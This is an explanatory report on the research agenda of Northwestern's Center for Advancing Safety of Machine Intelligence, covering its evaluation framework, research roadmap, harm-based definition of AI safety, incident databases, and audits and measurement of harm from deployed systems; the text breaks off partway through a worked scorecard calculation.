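# Safety as the prevention of harm: the research agenda of Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence

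## The center's origins, evaluation framework and research roadmap, 2020–2022

The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is a research hub at Northwestern University that studies how AI systems harm people once they are in use, and how to prevent that harm. The harm may be an injury, a financial loss or discrimination. "Machine intelligence" is the center's term for AI. In its early documents, the term mostly refers to machine learning, meaning programs that find patterns in past data and use them to predict, classify or recommend. Typical uses are credit scoring, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

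The approach comes from safety science, the study of how accidents and injuries happen and how to prevent them. Underwriters Laboratories, an American organization known for the UL mark on electrical goods, has practiced that science since the 1890s. It committed $7 million over three years to the center when it and Northwestern announced the hub on February 15, 2022, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Launches Research Hub for AI Safety, Equity* (2022). Kristian Hammond, a Northwestern computer science professor, became executive director. He wanted to "go beyond platitudes" and operationalize safety by turning it into steps that a developer or tester can carry out.

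Northwestern and UL Research Institutes had worked together since 2020 through the Machine Learning Impact Initiative. In *Exploring the Impacts of Machine Learning With Northwestern University*, UL Research Institutes described a plan to build a network of researchers, then develop a roadmap of what needed study, and in the long run create a hub. By the time CASMI opened, it already had a method and a first draft of its research agenda.

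The sponsor's history explains some of the method. In 1893 William Henry Merrill Jr., a young electrical engineer, inspected the new and unproven electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair. He then opened a small laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional organizations of fire insurers, and ran its first test on March 24, 1894. Standards grew out of shared research. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the laboratory joined other bodies around 1910 to study how building columns withstand fire, and testers still use the temperature curve from that work. In 1937 the laboratory set up a division for research on problems of general rather than proprietary interest.

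Three organizations now divide these jobs. According to UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Launches New Brands* (2022), UL Research Institutes is a nonprofit that does research, UL Standards & Engagement is a nonprofit that writes standards, and UL Solutions is a business that tests, inspects and certifies products. CASMI belongs with the research arm, but the commercial side helps pay for research. After selling part of its stake in UL Solutions in April 2024, UL Standards & Engagement said the proceeds would go to its own charitable work and to UL Research Institutes' safety science.

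### The Evaluation Framework

The center's method is for judging how a machine-learning system affects people. *A Framework for the Design and Evaluation of Machine Learning Applications* (Hammond, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021), a technical report of the Initiative, first described the method. *Separating facts and evaluation* (Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) explained the reasons for it and reported on early trials.

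Jenkins and colleagues argued that AI ethics principles were too general to be much use to developers. An opaque model, for example, may be harmless when it picks advertisements and unacceptable when it decides on loans. Governments, companies and professional bodies had published many statements of principle (by one count they cite, 96 since 2018), and most named the same few ideas, such as fairness and transparency. Studies of single systems give precise advice, but it seldom applies to other systems, and nobody could study every system. Jenkins and colleagues therefore chose to work between these two levels, on domains, meaning fields of use such as medicine, law or journalism.

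An evaluation has two phases. In the first, the evaluator collects facts, starting with the data. They ask where the data came from, whether the people who supplied them had reasons to distort their answers, and whether an input form nudged users toward certain responses. They also check whether anyone merged data sets, filled gaps or generated artificial examples, and whether this could have introduced errors. The evaluator then examines the algorithm, including which features the developers selected, how they trained and tested the model, how accurate and opaque it is, and how they retrain it. Retraining matters because a model that learns from the effects of its own predictions can end up confirming them.

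The last set of facts concerns interaction, which Jenkins and colleagues call the application layer. The evaluator records the system's role in a decision, who uses it, and whether those users can judge its output or are likely to trust it too much. For instance, if a system passes cases it cannot decide to a human, the evaluator notes only that this hand-off happens. The evaluator judges the hand-off in the second phase, because it may be sensible in a credit assessment but dangerous in a moving car.

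In the second phase, the evaluator compares the facts with the goals and values of the domain. A goal is an outcome that people in the field hope to bring about. Jenkins and colleagues mean an aspiration, so a doctor's wish for a larger income does not count. They suggest identifying goals by asking practitioners why people enter the field, what it honors at its award ceremonies and what outsiders expect of it. Values limit the acceptable ways of pursuing a goal. For example, a teacher who values honesty should not lie to students to interest them in a subject. Professional codes of ethics help identify both goals and values, so the exercise is easier in law or medicine than in fields without such codes.

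Jenkins and colleagues apply the idea to COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a convicted person is to commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that it overestimated the risk for Black people and underestimated it for white people, a finding that other researchers dispute. Jenkins and colleagues think that using even perfect predictions in parole hearings would trouble most people, because parole exists to return prisoners to society and a risk score draws the board's attention away from that purpose. Testing the program's accuracy could not have produced this objection, which depends on their account of what parole is for. The goals of law identified at their own workshop also include deterring crime and maintaining order, and a perfect forecast looks much more suitable for those.

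That workshop, in November 2020, brought together 52 researchers and practitioners. They split into groups of five to eight, and each group applied the framework to two or three cases from its own field. A second workshop followed in June 2021. The participants' main concern was that the framework left out profit, which is often the reason for building a system. Jenkins and colleagues replied that profit is not specific to any one domain and that the framework should counterbalance it, but they were willing to include it as a value on a par with fairness or speed.

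That reply raises the harder problem of how to weigh conflicting values, which Jenkins and colleagues left open. The groups also did not reach consensus on the goals and values of their fields in half a day. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems about right. Practitioners could use the vocabulary to make pointed criticisms of real systems, but the researchers report no comparison with other methods, so it is unclear whether it catches harms that another method would miss.

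### Health costs in place of health

A well-known case from medicine illustrates the two phases. Health is hard to measure, so developers often predict a proxy, something for which records exist, such as the cost of a patient's care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that health systems in the United States used to choose patients for extra care. Their findings fit easily into CASMI's framework, which came later.

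On data, the first phase would show that the program learned to predict cost, which reflects the care patients receive rather than the care they need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. On the algorithm, it would show that the model predicted cost well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. On interaction, it would show that patients with the highest scores qualified automatically for the extra-care program and that doctors could consider others with lower scores.

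In the second phase, the evaluator needs to know the goals and values of medicine. The list from the 2020 workshop includes diagnosing patients and making them better as goals, and fairness as a value. The program failed by these measures because Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, and this version cut the bias by 84 percent.

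However, the workshop's list also includes affordability, so someone whose main aim was to hold down spending could defend cost as the right thing to predict. That person would reach a different verdict from the same facts. This is the best argument for keeping the phases separate, because people who disagree about what the program is for can still agree on what it predicts and see exactly where they differ.

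Jenkins and colleagues argue that describing a system and judging it call for different methods and different experts, and are meant for different audiences. They do not claim that an evaluator can gather the facts without making value judgments. They grant that the line between facts and values in technology is controversial, and that designers' choices often carry values. Their division holds up for much of the first phase, since an evaluator needs no ethical theory to record, for example, that a model predicts cost.

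It holds up less well for the facts that mattered most in the health-cost case. Average figures for all patients would not have revealed the problem. Researchers found it because they compared Black and white patients, using chronic illness as the measure, and they did so because they already thought a racial gap in care would be unjust. The same difficulty arises in judging whether data represent a population, since someone first has to decide which groups to count. In practice, then, an evaluator has to go back and forth between facts and values, because the values of the domain suggest which facts to look for. Jenkins and colleagues leave room for this when they describe evaluation as a continuing conversation with developers and the people affected. A team that treated the first phase as finished before starting the second could easily miss important facts.

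### From unanswered questions to the Research Roadmap

In 2021, evaluators had no reliable way to answer some of the framework's questions, such as whether a data set represents a population or whether the way a system presents its answer skews the user's decision. Hammond and the other organizers compiled these gaps, and problems that researchers raised in workshops and conversations, into a research agenda. The first version dates from October 2021. Version 1.0, of May 2022, added questions and numbered them, and version 1.1, of August 2022, added a summary.

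CASMI's *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning Applications* (2022) has 19 themes and 193 questions, which follow the parts of the center's evaluation framework.

| Area | Themes | Questions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | 45 | Errors in gathering and cleaning, proxies, diversity in design, tools for detecting bias |
| Algorithms | 5 | 41 | Better algorithms, limits of machine learning, access to proprietary systems, simulation, checks during development |
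| Human-computer interaction | 4 | 41 | Design, attention and hand-offs, human errors of judgment, human skill as a remedy for machine weaknesses |
| Evaluation | 5 | 58 | Goals and values, measurement, rival ideas of fairness, self-reinforcing cycles, putting results to use |
| Policy and education | none | 8 | Misuse, incentives to report harm, public disclosure |

Some of the questions are narrow enough for a single experiment. Q1017 reads, "How can we assess the sensitivity of predictions to different choices of proxies?" A team could test this by training the same model on several proxies and comparing whom each version selects. Other questions challenge a common assumption. For example, companies often present human review as a safeguard, but Q1122 reads, "Is a 'human in the loop' helpful in correcting machine errors?"

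The most basic question in the document is Q1138, "What kinds of impacts count as harms and how do we measure them?" A center that means to prevent harm needs an answer before it can tell whether it has succeeded. The framework gives a partial answer, since damage to a domain's goals and values counts against a system, but it leaves out harms that cut across domains or that practitioners do not notice. The center returned to the question in a 2023 white paper that defined safety in terms of harm, and later in work on measurement modeling, the practice of stating and testing the assumptions behind a number.

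Theme D02, on proxies, uses health costs as one of its examples. CASMI observes that costs track health much better for insured patients than for others, so a model built on them will underestimate the needs of people with poor insurance or too little treatment. Q1010 calls for ways to test a proxy on subgroups as well as on the whole population. The 2019 study shows why the choice of subgroup matters. All of its patients had insurance, so comparing only insured and uninsured patients would have missed the racial gap.

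The list's stated purpose is to "inform and prioritize" research, but it does not rank its 193 questions or spell out what would settle any of them. Many begin with "Can we develop", and the answer to such a question is nearly always yes in some sense. Several overlap, such as Q1007 and Q1014, which both concern ways of testing whether a proxy is reliable. The list is less useful as a research agenda than as an unusually specific inventory of what an honest evaluator could not find out in 2022.

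The center's grants give a better idea of its priorities. According to CASMI, the first projects began in spring 2022 at six universities. Northwestern Engineering's *CASMI Celebrates Launch with Ribbon Cutting, Panel Discussion* (2022) reports that Hammond welcomed five lead researchers from other universities at the launch event that April, all of whom had also joined the center's governance advisory committee. Two of the five universities were the home institutions of Jenkins and of Leilani Gilpin, who had helped to write both the framework and the first roadmap. This overlap was natural enough for a new center, but it meant that some of the people doing the research had also helped to set its questions.

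CASMI's *Projects* page lists the awards, most of which can be matched to a theme by title. Michael Cafarella of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received funding for a system that tracks the provenance of data, meaning their origin and any later changes. According to theme D03, the lack of such records is a major reason why errors in data go unnoticed. Gilpin's project tests whether explanations of a model's output hold up against inputs designed to break them, which fits the questions on explanation in theme A05. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University studies how people make decisions with AI support, the subject of the interaction themes. Jenkins worked on quantifying impact, the subject of Q1138. Hammond applied the framework to predictive policing, where crime forecasts can send officers to particular places and so lead to arrests there.

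### What the roadmap covers and what it leaves out

The roadmap's introduction covers immediate injury, economic loss and discrimination, as well as slower effects on society: the future of work, the disruption of industries and the loss of jobs. But none of its 193 questions is directly about unemployment. The closest are Q1121, on how to train people whose skills fade as machines take over their tasks, and Q1154, which proposes a long-term study of how algorithmic decisions affect a group's economic opportunities.

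None of the roadmap's themes deals with systems that pursue aims of their own, a central worry in other parts of AI safety, though a few questions use similar wording. Q1048 is about designing reward functions, the scoring rules from which some systems learn. Q1101 is about when a machine should give up control to a human and when it should take control back, but it appears in a discussion of wandering attention, with self-driving cars as the roadmap's standard example, and is not about machines that resist their operators. In Q1129, a system is not "aligned" if it does not suit the domain in which people use it, as a risk score might not suit a parole hearing.

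Version 1.1 of the roadmap came out three months before ChatGPT, which partly explains why it treats language models almost entirely as a source of bias. On its *Research Roadmap* page, CASMI describes the roadmap as a living document that it will add to as new problems appear. In July 2026 the page still carried the summary from version 1.1 and mentioned no later version.

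## Defining safety by the harm that AI causes, 2023

One question in the roadmap was what kinds of impact count as harms. CASMI discussed this with AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other industries at a workshop, "Toward a Safety Science of AI," on January 19 and 20, 2023. According to Northwestern University's *Defining Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hammond wanted the participants to consider the range of possible harms to individuals, groups and society rather than settle on one view of safety.

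Alwyn Goodloe, a computer scientist who studies aerospace systems that must never fail in service, explained why the methods of older fields do not carry over easily to machine learning. Engineers check a system against a specification, a statement of what it should and should not do. In machine learning, the closest equivalent is a large, opaque data set. According to CASMI's *Workshop to Explore Safety Measurement in Artificial Intelligence*, Goodloe asked how to assure a system "when I don't know what it's supposed to do."

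Later that year, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond set out the workshop participants' consensus in a white paper, *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, and proposed five steps: identify the types of harm, map them to types of system, quantify them, remedy existing harm and prevent future harm. UL Research Institutes paid for both the workshop and the paper.

### Four meanings of "safe"

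People in aviation broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe, but Einarsson and colleagues found four possible meanings of safety for AI. A system could be safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, if it does less harm than the system it replaces, or if it could do less harm than that system in the future. They did not choose among these meanings or apply them to a single case, so the following application to driverless cars is not theirs.

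Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million miles of driving through June 2026. According to those figures, Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers, and in 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

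If "safe" means harming nobody, Waymo's cars are almost certainly not safe. Waymo says they had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). If that is an 82 percent reduction, about 185 such crashes still happened. The cars may not have caused all of them, but they very probably caused at least one.

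It is harder to say whether the cars do more good than harm. The benefits include more than half a million rides a week, and the harms include injuries and the work that human drivers lose, but there is no common unit for comparing them. Avoided crashes do not settle the question either, because counting them as a benefit already assumes a comparison with human drivers.

Waymo does well on that comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large advantage across about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles because Waymo keeps changing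 its software and vehicles.

Potential is by far the easiest test to pass, because even a car that crashed more often than people do would qualify if its maker could plausibly promise improvement. Such promises can fail. Waymo made corrections after its cars entered freeway construction zones in spring 2026, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the cars kept entering them. On November 11 the department barred the driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The department acted on the risk of injury, which has no clear place among the four meanings.

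Einarsson and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking which specific harms a system causes instead of whether the whole system is safe. They still needed a standard and ended up with two. Their ultimate goal is that new AI systems do no harm to humans, but the audits they propose would certify only that a system is free from known harms.

### Three types of harm and their causes

For the first step, identification, Einarsson and colleagues recommend learning from safety workers in older fields and analyzing past incidents. They sort harms by who suffers them.

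| Who suffers | Example | Usual cause, according to the white paper | Difficulty of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | An automated system fires an employee by mistake | Bugs and oversights in development | Often easy to fix, but hard to discover beforehand |
| Groups | A hiring program discriminates against women | Biased training data | Experts can spot the bias before development, but a later fix requires new or corrected data and retraining |
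| Society | A recommendation system radicalizes part of the public | A system working correctly at large scale, or malicious misuse | Hardest to detect and prevent, because each instance looks minor |

The type of harm does not depend on the number of victims. When a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and sent a group of people to the hospital, Einarsson and colleagues counted it as harm to individuals, because the accident did not single out any social group.

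The claims about cause are less convincing. Amazon's experimental hiring tool fits the claim about groups. Its developers reportedly trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, according to the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems*. The health-cost program fits less well, because its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. Someone could still call its data biased, since they reflected unequal care, but a developer who only checked the spending records for errors would have found nothing to fix.

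*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives a broader account of causes. Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, developed categories from more than 200 incidents and checked them against a random sample of 200. People cause some harm intentionally, by designing a system to do harm, misusing an ordinary one or attacking one. The rest comes from errors in the AI, failures of human oversight, or deploying a system where its use has harmful side effects.

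Several of these mechanisms harm groups without any biased training data. "Nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, overwhelmingly harm women and girls, and do so by design. Antisemitic users labeled pictures of portable ovens so that Google's image search returned them for the phrase "Jewish baby stroller."

Individuals also suffer harm that has nothing to do with a developer's bug. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists a $13,000 extortion scam in which criminals reportedly used AI to imitate the voice of a man's daughter. Biased data may still be the most common cause of harm to groups, but a developer who infers the cause of a harm from who suffered it could easily be wrong.

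### The AI Incident Database

Einarsson and colleagues planned to draw much of their evidence from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog that Sean McGregor began as a spreadsheet in 2018. McGregor was thinking of aviation, where investigators study past accidents to prevent new ones. The database's editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. The editors classify harm that has yet to occur separately, as "issues."

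Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors review it. They number each new incident and attach later reports of the same event to it. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the database, gives one reason for collecting several reports: people often disagree about how to describe what happened.

CASMI is a partner in the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit that runs the AI Incident Database, and Hammond sits on the nonprofit's board. In February 2024, the Digital Safety Research Institute, a part of UL Research Institutes that also works with CASMI, took on developing the database's software, according to the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). The institute also planned to use the records in its own research on AI assessment and consumer safety.

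In 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put the number of reports at 6,173 in May 2026, and by mid-November the incident numbers on the database's front page had reached 1828. These totals depend heavily on how incidents are collected. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated news monitor that listed about 18,900 incidents and hazards that same month.

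For the same reason, the database cannot show how common a harm is. Hoffmann notes that it overrepresents attention-grabbing cases because it depends on journalists. The editors' interests also affect what it includes. The 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 included a noticeable cluster from Kosovo because Atherton, the lead editor, had searched back through local coverage there. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of frequency.

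Harms without clear boundaries are hard to count as incidents. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this was one incident or one for every family, and when it began and ended. A similar question arises when a popular chatbot makes the same mistake with thousands of users. Some harms, such as the effect on education when students rely too much on AI, never appear as events. The database therefore works best for sudden, visible accidents and worst for slow harm to society, which Einarsson and colleagues most need help detecting.

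The second step, mapping, would use such records to show which kinds of system tend to cause which harms. Developers of a new recommendation system, for instance, could look up the problems that earlier ones had caused. By 2024 researchers had classified 214 of the database's incidents by kind of harm and 188 by technical cause. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a faster method, in which language models classify the reports under five schemes. It also describes a pilot study comparing eight models with expert reviewers. Faster classification will help developers find precedents, but the database will still reflect what journalists and editors chose to cover.

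### Severity and scale

The third step is to quantify harm, which takes more than a list of incidents. Einarsson and colleagues expect the amount of harm to depend on how badly a system affects each person and how widely people use it. Their example diagram shows severity on the vertical axis and scale on the horizontal axis. Accidents with autonomous vehicles appear at the top left because they are grave but few such cars are on the road. If companies add cars with the same accident rate, the accidents move right, toward the most dangerous corner. A harm that seems slight in one person can also become serious through scale. For example, a social media platform can make millions of people feel worse about their bodies every day.

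The white paper has the diagram but no formula. A simple one that fits it is:

total harm = rate of harm per use × severity × number of uses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless taxis seriously injure one person per million trips, and that each injury has a severity of 10,000. Five million trips cause five injuries, with a total severity of 50,000. Suppose also that a social media feed slightly lowers a user's mood in one session out of 100, with a severity of 1. Five million sessions cause 50,000 of these slight drops in mood, with the same total severity. If the feed grows to 500 million sessions, its total becomes 100 times that of the taxis.

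This calculation works only if one serious injury is exactly as bad as 10,000 slightly low moods. The white paper only ranks harms, which isn't enough to establish that ratio. It treats killing people as worse than firing them, and radicalization as worse than phone addiction.

Money is one possible unit for measuring harm, since courts and insurers already put prices on injuries. But compensation for lost earnings is higher for a rich victim than for a poor one, and there is no agreed price for discrimination. Health economists use years of healthy life, which could cover both injury and depression but not a wrongful arrest or public distrust of the news. Even with a perfect unit, some people would deny that any number of low moods could be as bad as one passenger's paralysis.

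Adding up only harms of a similar kind seems more sensible. Waymo does something like this when it reports injury crashes and serious-injury crashes separately, which lets readers judge the record without deciding how many minor injuries equal a death. The simple formula would also work poorly for some harms to society, because it treats each use as a separate contribution. For example, an online echo chamber may get worse for everyone in it as more people join.

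McGregor also says that researchers studying trends should track harm and exposure separately, for example by measuring crashes per mile. Autonomous cars can become safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road. If they drive ten times as many miles, their crash rate must fall to a tenth to keep the total number of crashes the same. Even if that total rises, roads can become safer overall if the cars replace more dangerous human drivers, but the diagram doesn't show that comparison.

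### Audits modeled on the UL mark

The last two steps, remedying and preventing harm, are the least developed. Einarsson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ways to persuade owners to fix harmful systems were "largely nonexistent" and that this part of their plan was "largely speculative." Workshop participants repeatedly suggested an audit modeled on the UL mark. UL cannot ban an unsafe appliance, but buyers look for its mark, so manufacturers have a reason to seek it. An AI developer could similarly submit a system to auditors to show customers that it was free from known harms.

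A mark of this kind needs a written standard to test against, which raises Goodloe's problem again. An auditor can specify how a car should brake, but it is much harder to list everything a general-purpose chatbot should and should not do. Developers also update software frequently, so a certificate may soon describe a system no longer in use. Einarsson and colleagues also suggest that certified developers would not have to worry about liability. That seems too optimistic, since a safety mark does not normally prevent an injured customer from suing.

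To prevent harm, they also wanted audits of new systems, partly because people outside a development team had no established way to influence its work. They expected legislation to be necessary eventually, but thought lawmakers first needed a community of experts who could tell them which harms to target. They also said that prevention was impossible until existing systems had been fixed. This is hard to reconcile with their advice that experts inspect data for bias before development, which a company could do for a new product while an older one was still causing harm.

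Some participants suggested using liability to put pressure on companies. This happened in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, one of the white paper's examples of harm to society. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. But *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that the threat of such lawsuits discourages companies from documenting harm, because plaintiffs could use the records against them. Liability may therefore help to remedy known harms while making new ones harder to identify. McGregor recommends that companies have their lawyers turn internal incident records into engineering requirements, and that governments begin by collecting reports of security incidents, which are less contentious. In the longer run he wants blameless reporting like that in aviation, where people report failures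 because they trust that the purpose is to prevent future ones.

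## Measuring harm in use and anticipating it by profession, 2023–2026

CASMI's January 2023 workshop produced a list of harms but no agreed way to measure them. Kristian Lum, a fairness researcher at the University of Chicago, told the participants that people find it hard even to agree on "what the underlying concept is," according to CASMI. The center devoted its next workshop, on July 18 and 19, to that problem. Abigail Jacobs, who teaches information science at the University of Michigan, organized it with CASMI for 32 scholars from universities, companies and government.

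Jacobs argued that understanding the impact of AI is "fundamentally a measurement problem" and called for a sociotechnical approach, which means studying a system together with the people and institutions that use it. Remi Denton of Google gave an example from a study in which 56 people with disabilities talked to chatbots. According to CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, one chatbot, asked for a story about a disabled person, wrote about John, a man with no legs who becomes a comedian and earns enough to buy two new legs. Participants found this style of story tragic and unrealistic. A filter for insults would probably let the story through, so a developer who wants to test for this harm needs disabled people to help define it.

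The center's sponsor had a different priority. Jill Crisman, who headed the Digital Safety Research Institute, said that "we desperately need automated measures of digital safety," according to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Sponsors Workshop on Measuring Safety in AI*. Automated tests are easy to repeat whenever a developer changes a system, but someone first has to establish that they measure the right thing.

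### From an idea to a number

Measurement modeling does that by stating and testing the assumptions that link an abstract idea to a number. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, who discussed the subject with Jacobs at the workshop, later helped to set out the steps. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels, which personality testing can illustrate:

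- The background concept is the broad and often disputed idea, here personality.
- The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as a list of four traits.
- The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces scores, such as a questionnaire or a program that reads résumés.
- The measurements are the scores of particular people.

Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument without explicitly defining the concept. If two tests of "personality" then disagree, nobody can tell whether they rest on different definitions or one is faulty. An explicit definition also lets more people take part in the debate, since a job applicant can object to the four traits without reading any code. A later version of the paper, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), applies the same scheme to the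 capabilities, behavior and impacts of generative AI.

An instrument then has to be reliable and valid. Reliability is consistency, and validity is the extent to which the instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists often start from a simple model:

observed score = true score + measurement error

If the error varies a lot from one occasion to the next, the same person gets very different scores and the instrument is unreliable. An instrument must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough, since a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms is consistent but useless. An outside auditor can therefore discredit a personality test by showing that its scores are inconsistent, even if psychologists never agree on what personality is.

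### Two hiring tools and one applicant

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) took this shortcut when auditing two commercial programs, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both predict a job seeker's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile, and employers can rank candidates by how well they match an ideal. CASMI lists the paper among its outputs, and Mona Sloane, a co-author, argued for such audits at the July workshop.

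Both programs score people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the four traits of the DiSC test. The DiSC website says that the scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening." Rhea and colleagues set that dispute aside and tested two things the vendors assumed. A person's résumé and LinkedIn profile should produce similar scores, since an employer could compare one candidate's résumé score with another's LinkedIn score. The file format of a résumé should not affect its scores.

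The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in data science, computing and engineering at New York University, who supplied 89 résumés and 92 LinkedIn addresses. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they ran the program on pairs of inputs that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect, and checked whether it put the students in the same order both times. They measured this by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means the order tends to reverse. They required at least 0.90, the bare minimum for decisions about individuals according to a standard textbook.

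The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits that each program scored.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | −0.310 to 0.297 (27 people) |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Same résumé, scored a month later | identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
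| LinkedIn profile, seven to ten months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

Crystal's result for résumés and LinkedIn profiles is the most damaging, because the researchers scored both on the same day and Crystal gave identical results when they repeated a run. The last row is weaker evidence because some students had probably updated their profiles in the meantime.

With Crystal, changing a résumé from plain text to PDF raised two people's steadiness scores from about 30 to about 60 and roughly halved two others' scores. If the same person scores 30 and 60, at least one score must be wrong by 15 points or more, whatever their true steadiness. The median steadiness score was 22 or 23 in every run, so an auditor who checked only medians would have missed these changes.

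The same weakness affects audits that test only for bias. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but a tool that scored people at random could easily pass one, because random scores average about the same for every group. Sloane warned the workshop about "audit-washing," in which a purely technical audit fails to examine the tool's basic assumptions.

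When a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI permanently connected the two and used the LinkedIn profile whenever it met that email address again. In one case it attached a participant's profile to the email address of someone the participant had named as a reference. The researchers also changed the score of a LinkedIn profile by submitting a linked résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial."

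Rhea and colleagues studied a narrow group, and both programs may have changed since 2021. They did not examine the "match" scores that employers see or follow anyone through a hiring process. Their finding that the tools were unfit for high-stakes decisions is a good reason not to use them. But they measured only a likely cause of harm, and nobody knows how many people missed an interview because of a file format.

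### Testing with users

Counting harm requires studying what people do with a system's output. On October 16 and 17, 2023, CASMI and Jacobs held a workshop in Washington with the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organization, and TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI. The workshop was about building a testbed, a controlled environment for assessing both how AI systems perform and how they affect society. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Workshop to Explore Sociotechnical Standards to Better Manage AI Risks* (2023), it started from the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The organizers wanted to expand the framework's coverage of measurement.

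NIST launched its own program of this kind, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in 2024 to study what happens when people regularly interact with AI "in realistic settings." MeriTalk describes three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, testers try to make it fail. Field testing examines how people use it under ordinary conditions. Only field testing would be likely to reveal, for instance, that a medical chatbot misleads patients who describe their symptoms badly, even though it answers exam questions correctly and refuses every dangerous request.

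Five organizations took part in the pilot, ARIA 0.1, which focused on large language models. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST assessed the applications by annotating the conversations and giving the testers questionnaires. The results feed into the Contextual Robustness Index, a set of metrics for how well a system holds up in different contexts. NIST combined them in "measurement trees," which summarize different kinds of evidence in one structure. NIST thinks the technique "holds great promise" for future evaluations.

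The program was still active in 2026, and on September 18 NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, which should make it easier for others to run one. ARIA's tests are much closer to actual use than the hiring audit was, but testers have less to lose than people who act on a chatbot's advice at home, and a test is usually too short to detect slow harms such as loss of skills.

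### The Human Impact Scorecard

Even good field data would not settle which effects matter or how to compare them. Ryan Jenkins, the philosopher who had helped write the Evaluation Framework, worked on these questions with a grant from CASMI. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) bases its Human Impact Scorecard on the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which judges how well a life is going by what the person can do and be. Its list has 12 capabilities, including living a life of natural length, bodily health, play, forming relationships and control over one's material conditions. Jenkins and Nericcio added a healthy natural environment themselves.

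To fill in a scorecard, the evaluator identifies the domain's goals and values, picks the capabilities that match them, and finds an established metric for each. In medicine, the metric might be the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health.

One of the three worked cases concerns a hospital that has to choose between two programs for detecting diabetic eye disease. According to the scorecard, a missed case costs the patient 2 QALYs and the staff 6 hours, while a false alarm costs the staff 3 hours. These figures are the same for both vendors, so the scorecard as printed cannot tell the hospital which program to buy. It also needs the error rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that program A misses 5 cases per 1,000 patients and raises 40 false alarms, while program B misses 10 and raises 20:

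- Program A: 5 × 2 = 10 QALYs lost, and 5 × 6 + 40 × 3 = 150 staff hours
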